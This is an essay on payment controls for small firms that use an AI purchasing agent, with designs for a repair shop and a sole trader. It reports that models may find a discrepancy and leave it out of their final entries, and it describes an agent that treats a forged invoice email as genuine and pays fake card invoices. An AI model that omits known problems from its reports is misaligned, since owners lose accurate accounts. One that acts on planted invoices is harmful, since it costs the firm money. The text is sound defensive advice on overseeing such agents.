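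The accounting firm GBQ describes how a restaurant owner might monitor payments. The owner looks through each day's bank activity and asks for the invoices behind some of the checks. Before the restaurant pays its bills, the owner reads the list for unfamiliar names and reviews a report of changes to vendors' details. GBQ says a reviewer should have at most read-only access to the accounts. A reviewer who could edit the accounts could also hide something in them.

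An outside bookkeeper can do the monthly reconciliation. The bookkeeper should get the statements from the bank and shouldn't be able to make payments, because otherwise the same person could both make payments and reconcile them.

Nobody seems to have tested whether small firms that follow this advice lose less money. ACFE's comparisons can't show this. The Punjab experiment supported a spending limit with a later audit, but it took place in a provincial government with an independent audit agency.

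Much depends on how well the owner does the review. According to training slides from Meals on Wheels America, whose members are mostly small charities, whether a director who reviews the bank reconciliation would catch a dishonest bookkeeper "depends on the quality of the review". The slides recommend a reviewer who knows the organisation's vendors and asks about every unfamiliar payment.

Some owners avoid the problem by doing everything themselves. *The Small Business's Guide To Compensating Controls* (Williams, 2026) mentions firms where the owner approves the bills, signs the checks and reviews the bank account. This is fairly safe against theft, since a sole owner has little reason to steal from the firm. But nobody else will notice if the owner pays a forged invoice.

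### Does an agent make a small firm less safe?

In many small firms, a single bookkeeper already holds most of the purchasing duties. A fair assessment therefore compares the risk of giving every duty to one agent with the risk of relying on that bookkeeper.

The agent is less likely than an employee to steal. But whoever controls its settings could bill the firm through a shell company for cleaning that was never done, and the agent would process the invoices without detecting the fraud.

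The agent may also be worse at accounting. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 160 month-end tasks at ten invented companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and an average of about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation tasks. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right every time.

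Newer models do better. The benchmark's leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, lists a top score of 71.5% on a set that now has 100 tasks. Most of a repair shop's bookkeeping is also easier than these tasks, but a firm still shouldn't assume that an agent can close its books unsupervised.

The kinds of mistakes models make matter as much as their scores. Mercor warns in *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* that a model may spot a discrepancy and then leave it out of its final entry. *FinBalance* (2026), a test that uses sets of invented business documents, found that models can write correct entries and then add them up into a wrong balance sheet. An owner who reads only the agent's summary could therefore miss a problem the agent had found, or worry about one that didn't exist. The accounting software should calculate the totals.

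An owner without accounting training may also trust the agent too much. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie of accountants who use AI. Senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its answers, even those it had marked as uncertain. Most small-business owners probably have less accounting experience than the junior staff did.

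### Can it be the second pair of eyes?

The opposing argument is that an agent gives a small firm a second checker it could not afford to hire. An AI system can review every payment the bookkeeper makes, every day. Only 17% of the small organisations in the ACFE survey had any data monitoring when they were defrauded.

*AuditCopilot* (2025) supports this claim. It tested language models on 5,000 invented ledger entries, 50 of which were anomalies, and also gave them scores from a standard statistical method for finding unusual data. One fairly small model, Mistral 8B, found 48 of the 50 anomalies and raised 12 false alarms. Traditional audit tests found all 50 but raised 942 false alarms. At five minutes each, the model's false alarms would take an hour to review, while those from the traditional tests would take more than 78 hours, or about two working weeks, which few small-business owners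 could spare.

The choice of model made a big difference. Llama 3.1 8B missed 11 anomalies, and Gemma 2B raised 685 false alarms.

Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Priced, not passed*. They planted errors in the accounts and tax filings of 30 invented Brazilian companies. Each company had one error that a fixed rule could detect, such as an entry posted twice, and one that needed judgement, such as a personal expense among the business ones. A program of fixed rules caught the first type at 28 of the 30 companies (93%). An agent running on Google's Gemini Hydrogen model caught only 58% of them, although it could have run the same rules. It also caught 58% of the errors that needed judgement, which the rules couldn't detect.

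That second figure is probably too high, because the agents could open a file with hints about the planted errors. A later study of 60 new companies combined a better set of rules with an agent's findings. The agent found 9 more real errors but raised 123 false alarms, and for most companies it cost more than it saved. A cheaper arrangement used the AI model only to copy out scanned documents and relied on the rules to find errors. Theodoro and Theodoro call all these results exploratory, but they suggest that a small firm should use fixed rules to look for duplicates, wrong totals and unknown payees, and an AI model to read the scans and point out anything else that looks odd.

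The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The traditional tests in *AuditCopilot* flagged nearly a fifth of the normal entries, while the rules in the Brazilian study looked for specific errors and raised few false alarms. A model can help sort the many alerts that broad rules produce, but it adds less when the rules are precise.

An agent can therefore make a small firm more or less safe, depending on the job it gets. If the bookkeeper pays the bills and an AI system reports unusual payments to the owner, the firm gains a check. That check works only if the bookkeeper can't control the system's settings and isn't the only one who receives its reports. If an agent pays the bills and also produces the reconciliation that the owner used to do, the firm loses the owner's check. Buying a second agent to check the first helps less than it seems to, because both may make the same mistakes.

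There is little data from real small firms. Choi and Xie's study included task data from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI accounting tools. According to Murray, accountants who used AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed records. A firm that closes its books a week sooner should find a bad payment a week sooner, but Murray gives no figures on fraud or losses. The accountants still supervised the AI, and 62% of those surveyed were concerned about its errors.

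Many small firms have hardly started using AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *The Next Accounting Revolution* cites a survey by Xero, which sells accounting software. In the survey, 65% of small businesses expected AI to be central to their operations soon, but 53% of owners said losing AI wouldn't affect their day-to-day work. There seem to be no published figures on how much small firms lose when AI agents do their buying.

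### A design for three people

A bicycle repair shop with an owner, an office assistant and a mechanic might spend about $96,000 a year on parts and supplies. In a typical week, it would make 12 small purchases averaging $60 and one larger order of about $1,125.

The shop opens a separate bank account for the agent, with a card that allows up to $300 per purchase. The Washington guide recommends a similar account for paying vendors, because it limits the money available. Every Monday, the owner reads the previous week's payments and then tops the account up to $1,000. The account must not allow overdrafts or automatic transfers from the main account.

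Topping up by hand has an advantage over an ordinary monthly limit, which resets whether or not anyone has looked at the spending. If the owner is ill for a month, the agent can spend only what is left of the $1,000. The shop may run out of brake pads, but that is much easier to notice than unchecked spending.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Request | Assistant or mechanic |
| Purchase up to $300 | Agent, with its card |
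| Larger order, or any order on credit | Agent prepares it, owner approves it |
| New payee | Owner, after calling the vendor; the bank accepts nobody else's approval |
| Delivery | Mechanic counts the goods |
| Payment from the main account | Owner, in the bank's app |
| Reconciliation | Outside bookkeeper, with statements direct from the bank |
| Agent's settings | Owner changes them, bookkeeper reads the history each month |

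The agent has no login for the main account. The owner should ask the bank to confirm that only the owner can add payees, since not every business account offers this restriction. The owner should also tell vendors that an order on credit is valid only if the owner confirms it, because the $1,000 limits the agent's payments but doesn't stop it from ordering more on credit.

The owner both changes the agent's settings and approves its orders, though a larger firm should not let one person do both. With a single owner, the main danger is a mistake, such as removing the $300 limit. The bookkeeper's monthly check of the history should catch that. If the shop has a second owner, that person should get the bank statements too.

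The owner spends 30 minutes a week on four checks.

| Check | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read every payment in the bank's app, then top up the agent's account | 8 |
| Compare the larger order with the quote, the stock and recent orders | 12 |
| Pick two purchases at random and find the goods in the shop | 5 |
| Read the bank's list of payees and the agent's recent setting changes | 5 |

At $60 an hour, these checks cost $1,560 a year. Checking one new vendor a month for 15 minutes adds $180. An outside bookkeeper who works two hours a month at $75 an hour costs $1,800. The total is $3,540, or about 3.7% of what the shop spends on purchases.

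Catching ordinary mistakes doesn't cover the cost of the checks. If 2% of spending goes to mistakes and the checks save 80% of that, the shop gets back about $1,500 a year. The remaining $2,000 or so of the cost has to be recovered by preventing fraud. Nobody knows whether the checks prevent that much, but they would break even if they cut the yearly chance of a $20,000 fraud by ten percentage points, or of a $126,000 fraud by 1.6 points.

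The real extra cost is probably lower, because the shop needs someone to prepare its accounts for tax anyway. An owner who will do only one of the weekly checks should read the payments. This takes eight minutes a week, costs about $416 a year and can reveal theft and mistakes.

### A false invoice and a bad order

An email arrives with an invoice for $1,180 and new bank account details. It seems to come from the shop's usual parts supplier, and the agent treats it as genuine.

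The agent can't pay, because the amount is over its card limit and it has no access to the main account, so it prepares a payment for the owner instead. The new account isn't on the bank's list of payees, so the owner phones the supplier on the number the shop has always used and learns that the supplier hasn't changed banks. The attempted fraud has taken 15 minutes of the owner's time, which costs the shop $15.

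Nearly all the protection against this fraud depends on a busy owner making one phone call. If the owner skips it, the shop loses $1,180, and the bookkeeper's reconciliation won't reveal the theft because both sets of records will show the payment.

A more careful fraudster might send five invoices for $240 each, all with a link to pay by card. The agent could pay four of them, totaling $960, before its account ran out. On Monday the owner would see four payments to an unfamiliar name, freeze the card and dispute the charges. If the bank can restrict the card to a list of shops, none of the payments would go through.

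The office assistant could also try a classic billing fraud and invent a cleaning company that charges $450 a month. Calling the vendor may not expose this, because the assistant's friend could answer the phone. But the owner works in the shop and would know that nobody had cleaned it. A fake bill for "website maintenance" would be harder to spot, so the owner should ask to see the result of any service before approving the first payment.

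For the bad order, suppose the agent buys 12 bicycle chains for $264 on Monday afternoon. It loses track of the order and buys 12 more on Wednesday and another 12 on Friday. Each delivery matches its order and invoice. The three orders come to $792, which leaves $208 in the account, too little for a fourth.

The mechanic will probably mention the second box. If not, the owner will see three identical payments the following Monday. The shop needed the first box, and returning the other two at a 15% fee costs about $79. If the agent had tried to order 120 chains at once for $2,640, the owner would have had to approve the order on a screen that also showed the stock figures.

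The design won't catch every mistake. If the agent buys the wrong brake pads for $35, the mechanic will find out when they don't fit. The owner shouldn't try to prevent all such mistakes, because spending even five minutes checking each small purchase would take another hour a week.

### A design for a sole trader

A freelance photographer who works alone has no staff who could steal or notice a mistake. The only independent parties are the bank and an outside accountant. Say the photographer spends $24,000 a year and makes about 20 purchases a month.

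The first decision is whether the agent should pay for anything. It can compare prices and fill the basket, and the photographer can then approve the payment. At 20 purchases a month and one minute each, approval takes four hours a year, worth $240, so letting the agent pay saves at most that much. A sole trader who doesn't mind this work can avoid most of the risk by approving each payment.

If the photographer does want the agent to pay, the agent gets a prepaid card, which the photographer loads by hand with up to $400. Every bank transfer needs the photographer's approval in the bank's app. A new payee has to wait until the next day, and the photographer calls the vendor in the meantime. Approving something twice is a poor substitute for approval by two people, but a request that seemed urgent at 11 pm may look strange in the morning. Some banks can enforce the delay, but otherwise it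 depends on the photographer's self-discipline.

The accountant has read-only access to the bank account and spends an hour each quarter checking every new payee, every recurring charge and the documents behind ten other payments. The photographer spends five minutes a week reading the card payments and ten approving transfers. The photographer's time, at $60 an hour, costs $780 a year, and the accountant's, at $100 an hour, costs $400, for a total of $1,180.

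Suppose a fake invoice arrives for $1,800 of camera hire, listing a new bank account. The agent prepares the transfer but can't make it. The bank asks the photographer to approve the new payee and may warn that the name doesn't match the account. The photographer calls the hire company the next day and discovers the fraud.

If the photographer approves the transfer without calling, no one else will stop it. The accountant may not see the payment for three months, and by then the money will probably be gone. The Washington guide likewise tells small governments not to rely on an audit to discover fraud. The accountant is more useful for catching small recurring charges. If the agent signs up for a $45 monthly subscription just after one review, the next review should find it after about three payments, or $135.

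A bad order is less serious. If the agent buys a $350 studio light that the photographer already owns, the card has $50 left. The photographer sends the light back and pays the postage.

A sole trader can get more frequent reviews for free by copying the Washington guide's idea of swapping oversight with a neighbour. Two photographers who trust each other could spend 15 minutes a month reading each other's bank statements and asking about anything odd, such as an unexplained $45 charge. Neither needs any accounting knowledge to do this.
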